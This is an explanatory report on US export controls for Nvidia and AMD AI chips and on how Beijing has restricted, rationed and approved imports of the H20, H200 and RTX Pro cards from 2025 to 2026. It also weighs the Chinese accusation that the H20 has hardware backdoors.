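# China's chip self-reliance policy and the bargaining value of access to Nvidia chips

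## What chips has Washington offered China, and when is access an inducement?

China's chip self-reliance policy is the Chinese government's programme to replace foreign semiconductors, and the foreign machines that make them, with Chinese products. It has developed alongside US export controls, which since 2022 have kept the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China's legal market. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of those chips and pays TSMC of Taiwan to manufacture them. In 2025 President Donald Trump's administration began to relax some of the controls, but Beijing then blocked, rationed or discouraged many of the newly permitted purchases.

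Access to American chips is an obvious thing for Washington to offer in trade talks or a future agreement on AI, and its bargaining value depends on how much Beijing wants it. Much of the evidence comes from press reports citing unnamed officials and company staff, since Beijing publishes few of its instructions on the subject.

### What an AI chip does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. It does thousands of multiplications at once, while a laptop's central processor handles a few varied instructions at a time. Engineers rate an accelerator's speed in trillions of operations per second, and the rating depends on how many bits each number takes up. Much training uses 16 bits, and work that needs less precision uses 8 or 4.

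To train a model, thousands of chips process vast amounts of text or images for weeks, repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The chips must constantly exchange results, so the links between them matter almost as much as the chips. Inference, which means running the finished model for users, needs fewer chips per request, but a popular service handles a great many requests.

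Inference also depends on memory speed. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, each roughly a word, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes, Nvidia's H200, which moves about 4,800 gigabytes per second, can read them about 68 times a second. A card that moves 1,400 gigabytes per second can read them only 20 times, so a single user waits more than three times as long for the same answer, however fast the card multiplies. Serving many users together reduces the effect, because they share each reading of the weights, but does not eliminate it. The fastest chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and mounted beside the processor. China has difficulty making HBM in volume.

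A speed rating also leaves out software. Developers were writing AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, long before the present boom. To move to Huawei's Ascend accelerators, the main Chinese alternative, they have to adapt and debug that code. Until they finish, which may take months, an Ascend chip may do less useful work than an Nvidia chip with the same speed rating.

### The US rules from 2022 to 2026

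The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls and licenses exports of controlled products. In October 2022 BIS extended the controls to AI chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with two models for China, the A800 and H800, that had slower links. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test and based the limits on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The new rules covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as some slower data-centre chips with high performance for their area of silicon. Both the A800 and H800 were now controlled. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, which kept it outside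 the controls. Nvidia derived it from the much more powerful H100 but gave it faster memory.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales by requiring a licence for them. Three months later it told Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales, although Nvidia said at the time that the government had not published a regulation codifying the arrangement.

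The April restriction limited memory bandwidth as well as computing performance. Press reports put the bandwidth limit at about 1,400 gigabytes per second. The RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia introduced in September 2026, moves 1,398 gigabytes per second, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*. The limit probably explains that figure. An earlier card with the same amount of memory, the RTX Pro 6000D, went on sale only in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*. Both cards use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM.

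According to a legal summary on JD Supra, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. This was a much larger offer than the H20, because the H200 does nearly seven times as much 16-bit arithmetic. The H200 belongs to Hopper, the Nvidia generation before the current Blackwell chips.

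The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into regulation on 15 January 2026. It had previously reviewed applications to export such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them by default. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, well below the limit, but the MI325X's is about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit to include AMD's chip.

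To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must certify that its sales of the chip to China and Macau, measured in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), do not exceed half of what US customers have received for use in the United States since the chip first shipped. The exports may not delay US customers' orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips or divert factory capacity from those orders. An independent, US-headquartered laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also excludes military and intelligence users, including remote ones, and asks for a list of the intended remote customers in China and several other countries. A cloud company that rents out the chips needs BIS approval to pass model weights trained on them to a customer not named in the licence application.

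The 25 per cent charge is not part of that rule. Washington collects it as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The tariff has the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan but in practice cannot ship it directly to China, because exports from abroad still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The chips therefore have to pass through American customs, where the tariff is due. This route may also be meant to avoid the US constitution's ban on taxing exports. Even so, in December 2026 Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, accused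 Trump and Nvidia of breaching the constitution with the fees, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*.

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips to companies with Chinese ties, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The total was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these figures in November, according to the Associated Press report *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The approvals only permitted sales, and Beijing was withholding its own consent to large imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November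 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" them. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restriction, so the halt does not look like the result of a new American ban.

This relaxation did not extend to Blackwell chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that supplying them to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China requires a licence, wherever the company itself is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Some officials feared that Chinese firms had already bought Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*; others disputed that the gap had ever existed. Chinese companies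 that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips could also rent time on them in foreign data centres, a gap described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. On 16 November the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips bound for overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese firms. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), the rule takes effect after 90 days, which means mid-February 2027.

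| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | US rules on sale to China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 148 | 96 GB HBM | 4,000 | Needs a licence; Washington has been willing to grant one since summer 2025 |
| H200 | about 990 | 141 GB HBM | 4,800 | Case-by-case licence since January 2026; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
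| RTX Pro 6000D | up to about 190 (estimate) | 84 GB graphics memory | about 1,400 | China-only product, built to fit under the US limits |
| RTX Pro 5500 | up to about 210 (estimate) | 84 GB graphics memory | 1,398 | Complies with the US limits |
| B300 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 to 2,500 | 288 GB HBM | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The two estimates start from the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, which does about 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The RTX Pro 5500 has 170 active processing units, the same as the 5090, and the 6000D has 156, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. Nvidia may have slowed either card to satisfy the rules, so the estimates are best treated as upper limits. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* describes the RTX Pro 5500 as "fully compliant" with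 US restrictions.

A chip's usefulness for AI depends on its memory bandwidth and its links to other chips, as well as its arithmetic speed. The RTX Pro 5500 may well be faster at arithmetic than the H20, but it has about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth and lacks the fast direct links that let data-centre chips train a large model together. The H20 is poor for training but respectable for inference. Of the products Washington has allowed, only the H200 is strong at both, and a B300 is still more than twice as fast at arithmetic.

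### Who decides in Beijing

Even with an American licence, a Chinese buyer may still need import approval, which is Beijing's permission to buy a foreign AI chip or bring it into the mainland. Chinese officials often convey their wishes through informal guidance, meaning unpublished instructions to companies.

Three bodies come up most often in reports of these decisions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, including data protection and network security, and can summon suppliers over suspected risks in their products. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees and promotes the electronics and telecommunications industries. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, drafts the five-year plans and reviews large investment projects, including data centres. The customs service enforces import decisions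 at the border, while the commerce ministry handles trade negotiations and China's own export controls. A chip purchase can therefore be treated as a matter of security, industrial policy or planning, depending on which agency handles it, and the officials who negotiate with Washington are not necessarily the ones who tell Alibaba what to buy.

China's self-reliance policy is older than the American controls on AI chips. Beijing set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and a year later its industrial plan Made in China 2025 set targets for the domestic share of key components. US sanctions on the telecommunications companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 turned an industrial goal into an urgent security concern, because they showed that Washington could cut off a large Chinese company's supplies by administrative order. The controls of 2022 and 2023 extended that concern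 to AI. The policy now covers the whole supply chain, including chip design, memory and manufacturing equipment, and the fund's third round raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. Because the policy predates the controls, there is little reason to expect that lifting them would end it.

### When access is an inducement

An inducement is a benefit that one state offers another in return for something the other would not otherwise do. Many chip sales do not meet that definition, because a government may license exports for the revenue or to keep foreign developers using its companies' technology. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler gave the second reason when the January rule came out, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that allowing the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Reuters account in AsiaOne, by contrast,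 describes the licences as an agreement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated. The same licence can serve American interests and be part of a negotiated agreement, but if Washington would have allowed the sales anyway for its own benefit, Beijing has no reason to give anything in return. Establishing what Beijing did give requires looking at the trade talks.

Whether a licence for the H200 looks like a favour also depends on the baseline. It does to an American negotiator, who compares it with the ban that came before. A Chinese negotiator who thinks the ban was illegitimate will compare it with the years before 2022, when Chinese companies bought Nvidia's best chips freely, and will see the partial return of something taken away.

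Access to chips works as an inducement only if the recipient wants it. Companies such as Tencent and ByteDance would use the chips, but the Chinese government would have to make the concession, and it may value the chips differently. Strong demand from the companies shows that the chips are useful, but it influences Beijing only to the extent that Beijing shares the companies' priorities or feels pressure from them.

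For access to be an inducement, China must also be unable to get equally good computing power elsewhere. The value of the offer is the gap between what it provides and what China can get from domestic chips, rented foreign data centres and smuggling. Suppose licensed chips would let a Chinese laboratory do 100 units of work a year, and the same money spent elsewhere would buy 70. The offer is then worth 30 units to the laboratory. If Huawei's next product raises the 70 to 90, the offer loses two-thirds of its value without any change in American policy. Washington can also raise the value of a licence by restricting the alternatives. The November rule on foreign data centres should have this effect, because it leaves China less capacity to rent.

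The last condition is that the buyer trusts the supply to continue. Washington allowed H20 sales, stopped them and allowed them again within the first seven months of 2025. The January rule also leaves H200 sales to official discretion. For example, BIS can disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", which suspends case-by-case review for any exporter using that laboratory until it finds another. If the laboratory in the earlier example expects an even chance of a cut-off before delivery, its 30 units shrink to an expected 15, not counting the harm from planning around chips that never arrive.

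Distrust lowers the value of future access more than that of chips already delivered, though. An H200 running in a Chinese data centre keeps working after Washington cancels the next licence, so a buyer who expects a cut-off has some reason to buy as many as it can beforehand. It has less reason to make longer commitments, such as designing data centres around Nvidia's hardware or letting domestic suppliers go without orders. A single large delivery could therefore tempt a government that would never agree to depend on a yearly quota.

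## How has Beijing held back Nvidia's chips since 2025?

Chinese officials have held back Nvidia's AI chips by privately telling companies what not to order, holding shipments at customs, pursuing an antitrust case against Nvidia and making buyers apply for permission for each purchase. Beijing appears never to have published a ban on the H20, the H200 or the other Nvidia AI chips that Washington lets China buy. Most accounts come from Bloomberg, Reuters, the Financial Times and The Information, a technology news site. They broadly agree on the direction of policy at a given moment, but less on numbers.

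### Guidance against the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D

Washington let H20 sales resume in July 2025, and within a month Chinese officials were discouraging them. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over an alleged backdoor in the H20, which Nvidia denied. On 12 August Bloomberg reported that the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies advising against using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. In some of the notices, the authorities asked why the company needed an H20 when it could buy a Chinese chip. The Information reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others to suspend purchases.

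Guidance like this usually has no explicit legal force. An official calls in a company or writes to it, asks about its plans and states a preference. That preference can still work like an order, because Alibaba needs the same agencies' goodwill for data-centre projects, new services and much else. Some officials may also deliver the message more strictly than others, which could be why Bloomberg's sources described discouragement while The Information's sources described a suspension.

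Nvidia's accounts provide evidence of the effect that doesn't depend on unnamed sources. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, the month Washington imposed its licence requirement. In August Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, told investors that Nvidia might ship between $2 billion and $5 billion of the chips in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased. Sales came to about $50 million. Slow American licensing probably explains some of the shortfall, but Kress said that large orders had not come, and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

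On 17 September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards and had begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers. The CAC's public accusation had concerned only the H20, so this order suggested that the objection went beyond that chip.

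### Antitrust and customs checks

Two days before that report, China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the anti-monopoly law. This was one of the few steps Beijing took in public. The case concerns Nvidia's 2020 purchase, for about $7 billion, of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment that links the chips in a data centre. SAMR had approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia keep supplying its accelerators and Mellanox's equipment to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. US export controls later barred Nvidia from selling its best accelerators to China, so complying with them risked breaching that condition. SAMR did not say which conditions Nvidia had breached, and said it would investigate further.

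An antitrust case can expose Nvidia to a fine, which Chinese law caps at 10 per cent of a company's sales in the previous year, but it does not block chips from entering China. SAMR can choose when to raise or drop the threat. The finding came out while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid. Both governments evidently regarded such cases as negotiable. In November 2025 the White House said that China had agreed, as part of a trade truce, to end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies.

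On 10 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that China had sent teams of customs officers to major ports to inspect semiconductor shipments. The teams first checked that companies had obeyed the guidance on the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, and later looked for any advanced chip that had entered the country in breach of US controls. According to the newspaper, customs had previously let such chips through if the importer paid the duty. The checks therefore also made smuggling harder, and Beijing was in effect helping to enforce US rules that it publicly opposed.

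### The H200 between approval and delivery

The H200 was a better chip than either of those, and Beijing took longer to decide how to respond. Within a day of Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators planned to limit access to the chip. Buyers would probably have to submit a request and explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs.

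On 7 January 2026 The Information reported that officials had asked some companies to pause their H200 orders. A week later, just after BIS announced its new licensing rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country. Officials had also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless they had to. One of Reuters' sources considered this a ban for the time being, but thought it might change. The Information described an exception for special cases such as university research.

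On 28 January, while Nvidia's then chief executive Jensen Huang was visiting China, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of imports, allowing ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s together. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer known for its openly released models, also received approval. But the NDRC was still drafting the conditions attached to these approvals, and the buyers did not place orders.

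A month later, on 24 February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The Taiwanese server maker Inventec said that units appeared "stuck on the China side", according to Particle.news' *U.S.-Approved Nvidia H200 Shipments Stall at China's Border*, an automated news summary. In May Kress said that the H200 had yet to bring in any revenue from China. "We are uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country," she added, as quoted in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The approval's unfinished conditions had delayed the chips for months, much as a ban would have.

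The NDRC decides on each purchase case by case, according to a Financial Times account in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. This gives officials finer control than a ban or a tariff, because they can set a different number of chips for each company, ask what the chips are for, decide where the company may install them, or leave a request unanswered.

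Beijing can easily reverse these restrictions because it has not published them. When it moved from a near-ban to approvals within two weeks in January, it had no regulation to repeal or public position to abandon. Unpublished orders are also harder to challenge under World Trade Organization rules, which restrict import bans and require members to publish their trade regulations. In trade talks, Chinese officials can deny that a restriction exists or offer to relax it. In July 2026 Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China's position on American chip exports had been consistent, and that it opposed "the politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation of technological and economic issues". Liu did not acknowledge in the statement that China was restricting the same chips.

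The secrecy creates problems for both sides. Chinese companies cannot plan a data centre around chips that an official may refuse next month. American negotiators would find it hard to verify a promise to lift an order that Beijing never admitted giving, and would have to judge compliance by chip deliveries.

### The quota of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s. Each company had to say how many it needed and why. The government had not settled the total, but it might be fewer than 200,000, less than half the number Reuters had reported in January for three companies alone. The Straits Times noted that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

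The permission was for training. Officials wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story that also describes the July plan. This division reflects Nvidia's lead, which is greatest in training, but it is hard to enforce because the same H200s can train a model one month and serve users the next. Beijing would have to inspect data centres or trust the companies' word.

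A week later, on 14 July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong, and called the quantity "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

The first substantial deliveries came in the following weeks. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to the Financial Times story relayed by Tom's Hardware on 19 August. Reuters gave the same figures that day and added that a few other companies might soon get similar shipments (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Their American licences allowed ByteDance and Tencent to buy far more, up to 100,000 chips each according to the Financial Times. Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of these chips off the mainland,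 and regulators were directing them to Hong Kong.

Hong Kong is part of China but a separate customs territory, so a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has not entered the mainland market. But the United States has treated the city as part of China for export controls since 2020. An H200 there has therefore passed the American controls and still needs Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

### A reversal on workstation cards

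In September 2026 the MIIT asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other firms to report their plans to buy Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). The ministry also asked how they would use the cards, and told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases. ChinaTechNews' *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) attributes these details to two people who spoke to The Information. Reuters said it could not immediately verify them.

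The RTX Pro 5500 is closely related to the card that the CAC had told companies to stop buying a year earlier, so Beijing had become more willing to accept a product of roughly the same power. The agency in charge had also changed, from the CAC to the industry ministry, although it is unclear from the reports whether that affected the outcome.

Companies then placed very large orders, and Nvidia's supply became the bottleneck. By November Nvidia could fill only about 1 per cent of the orders, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*.

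### Licences and deliveries

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence records that can be used to compare Washington's restrictions on the H200 with Beijing's. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to publish information that the law normally keeps confidential (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

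Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report that draws on the committee's documents. Nvidia asked on 19 December 2025 to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. These requests may exceed what buyers planned to use, since a company that expects rationing has reason to ask for more than it needs.

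EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) separates Nvidia's approvals from AMD's for the largest buyers:

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
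| **Subtotal** | **272,000** | **300,000** |
| Other buyers, both suppliers | 307,868 | (combined) |

The repeated figure of 75,000 looks like a limit on how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier. Tencent got about a sixth of the H200s that Nvidia had asked to sell it. Of the 879,868 chips, at least 272,000 and at most about 580,000 were Nvidia's. The maximum assumes that every chip in the last row was an H200. EconoTimes' wording leaves it slightly unclear who supplies Kuaishou. If Nvidia does, the maximum rises to about 655,000.

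The records list permissions as of 11 May and mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". Public debate has sometimes confused approvals with shipments. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, as saying that over 30 per cent of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. His figure fits the approvals, since Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent. The Pentagon added some recipients to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Bloomberg Law reporting cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

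Far fewer chips reached the mainland. One source in the November Reuters story on Hong Kong said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, which would total 30,000 to 60,000 if "several" means three to six. Three people also said small quantities had arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes, but gave no numbers.

Between about 5 and 22 per cent of the H200s licensed by May seem to have reached the large companies by early November, depending on how many of the licences were Nvidia's and how many companies "several" covers. Washington's approval rate was about a quarter, so at most points in that range Beijing's rationing was tighter than Washington's. Part of the shortfall is due to the American rule, which requires laboratory tests and a trip through US customs, and Nvidia said that the review and licensing process had taken more than half a year. But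 Kress's doubts in May were about Chinese imports, and the analyst Patrick Moorhead also attributed the low sales to Beijing's refusal to authorise them, according to Inquisitr.

Further BIS approvals reported in July included ones for a unit of the telecommunications company ZTE and two other Chinese firms, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

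### The stockpile in Hong Kong

On 6 November 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Nvidia, the MIIT, the NDRC and the Hong Kong government did not comment.

If the report is right, Beijing was holding up roughly ten or twenty times as many H200s as it had let in. The chips would also be mostly idle in Hong Kong. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need about 750 megawatts before cooling, and the city's total peak demand is roughly 10,000 megawatts. Tom's Hardware had already said in August that Hong Kong could not power the chips that Beijing wanted companies to keep there.

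A stock of 600,000 chips, however, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to 25 October. In December 2025 Reuters put the H200's price for Chinese buyers at about $27,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips.

Chinese market prices don't support such a low figure. Reuters reported in November on an offer of more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. That implies an earlier price of about 2 million yuan, or around $35,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the server.

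Earlier quarters cannot fill the gap either. Kress said in May that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China, and Kessler's testimony shows that shipments were still trivial in mid-July, less than two weeks before that quarter ended. The report of the stockpile appeared twelve days after the next quarter ended, and Nvidia's forecast for the period that followed included no licensed Hopper sales.

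The most likely explanation for the difference between the figures is that Nvidia still owned most of the chips. A company normally records a sale when control of the goods passes to the customer, so unsold stock in a Hong Kong warehouse would not appear in revenue. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. With the roughly 89,000 it sold in the quarter, the total is close to 600,000.

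The match may be a coincidence, though, and the explanation has other problems. The August report does not say that Nvidia's half a million chips were in Hong Kong. To ship them there legally, Nvidia would have had to pay the 25 per cent US tariff. On 600,000 chips, it would have risked about $4 billion before Beijing had agreed to admit them. Kessler's statement also covered Hong Kong, so nearly all the chips would have had to arrive after mid-July, at an average of more than 5,000 a day. Some would also have needed approval after May, because 600,000 is slightly more than the highest likely number of Nvidia chips licensed by then.

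Reuters' sources may therefore have counted chips set aside in several places for Chinese customers, or orders that Nvidia had not yet filled. The public figures do not show which, but they do rule out Chinese companies having bought and paid for 600,000 H200s under the licences. It is safer to conclude that Nvidia sold fewer than 100,000, that perhaps half of those reached the mainland, and that a much larger number awaited Beijing's decision.

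The harm from Beijing's refusal depends on who owns the chips. If Nvidia owns them, Chinese companies lose computing power while they wait, but it is Nvidia's money that is tied up in the stock, and Nvidia can still sell it elsewhere. If the Chinese companies own them, Beijing is stopping its own industry from using chips it already owns.

### Nvidia stops shipping

When Kress announced the halt in licensed Hopper shipments on 17 November, she did not say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne. Two days later, in a statement quoted by Inquisitr, Nvidia referred to "the limited shipments we made under the H200 program" and said that BIS had authorised them. The word "limited" fits a few tens of thousands of chips better than several hundred thousand.

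Beijing's import limits are the simplest explanation. A company with a large stock of H200s that China will not let in has little reason to send more. But politics in Washington may have contributed. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before in a scandal that increased congressional scrutiny of Nvidia's business with China. Mast's committee was about to publish licence applications that named two firms Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts". Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that after the results, Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, described a world in which "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", which could refer to Beijing or Washington.

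The halt covers only the licensed Hopper products. Customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue, according to Inquisitr. If total revenue was at least the $57 billion Nvidia earned in the same quarter of 2025, those customers spent at least $5.4 billion, more than twice the licensed Hopper sales. The rest of their spending may include gaming and workstation cards, and chips for data centres abroad.

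The trade may not be over, even though Nvidia's forecast leaves out Hopper chips. Nvidia had also left China out of its forecast in May, when Kress doubted that Beijing would admit any H200s. Beijing began letting some in that summer, and Nvidia then earned revenue from them.

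## Are the security accusations against Nvidia's chips well founded?

The Chinese government alleged in July 2025 that Nvidia's H20 chip posed security risks, but no one has published evidence that the chip contains a hidden tracking or shutdown function. The general worry behind the allegation is easier to defend, because members of the US Congress want exported chips to be traceable, Nvidia already offers software that can locate them, and Chinese engineers cannot fully inspect a chip that an American company designed.

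### The summons of July 2025

Chen's *For Nvidia* (2025) points out that the CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume and days after trade talks in Stockholm. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's notice in full. The CAC asserted that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It also said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature. It required Nvidia to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting material.

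A vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker can exploit, while a backdoor is a hidden way in that someone built on purpose. Nvidia's products have vulnerabilities. In the same month as the summons, the security company Wiz disclosed a serious one in the Nvidia software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' programs apart, and Nvidia issued a fix. Such flaws are common in complicated software and don't suggest intent.

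Neither of the CAC's two supporting points was about the H20 itself. The features lawmakers want in future chips do not show what is in existing ones, and a company can have a mature technology without having installed it. The CAC did not name its experts, but it may have been thinking of Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, who told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's chips. Foster was then planning a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, which would explain why the CAC mentioned remote shutdown.

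Chinese media differed in how strongly they stated the accusation. A report by the state news agency Xinhua in China Daily, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), said only that Nvidia's chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks", and the state broadcaster CGTN used the same words in *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025). The business magazine Caixin went further than the notice in its *CX Briefing* (2025), reporting that the CAC had asserted that tracking and shutdown technologies were built into the H20.

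State media were harsher. The day after the summons, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called on Nvidia to provide convincing proof that its chips were secure. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, claimed that the H20 could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor, but neither it nor People's Daily published a test of the chip. The account also complained that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, which are not security concerns.

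The legal consequences were slight. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs, and the maximum fine for a company that fails to fix or report a security flaw is 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious, because a product that fails one can lose government agencies and state-owned companies as buyers. The CAC appears never to have announced a review of the H20 or any findings from the explanations it demanded.

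### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper on the evening of the summons that its chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to access or control them remotely. Huang repeated the denial in August, as 德正 (2025) reports for Deutsche Welle's Chinese service.

Nvidia made its fullest case in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. A kill switch is a built-in control that lets someone disable a chip remotely. Nvidia argued that any such control would be a single point of failure, because a hacker who learned to operate it could disable equipment in hospitals or air-traffic systems. It rejected the comparison with the remote-wipe feature on smartphones, because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature and can turn it off.

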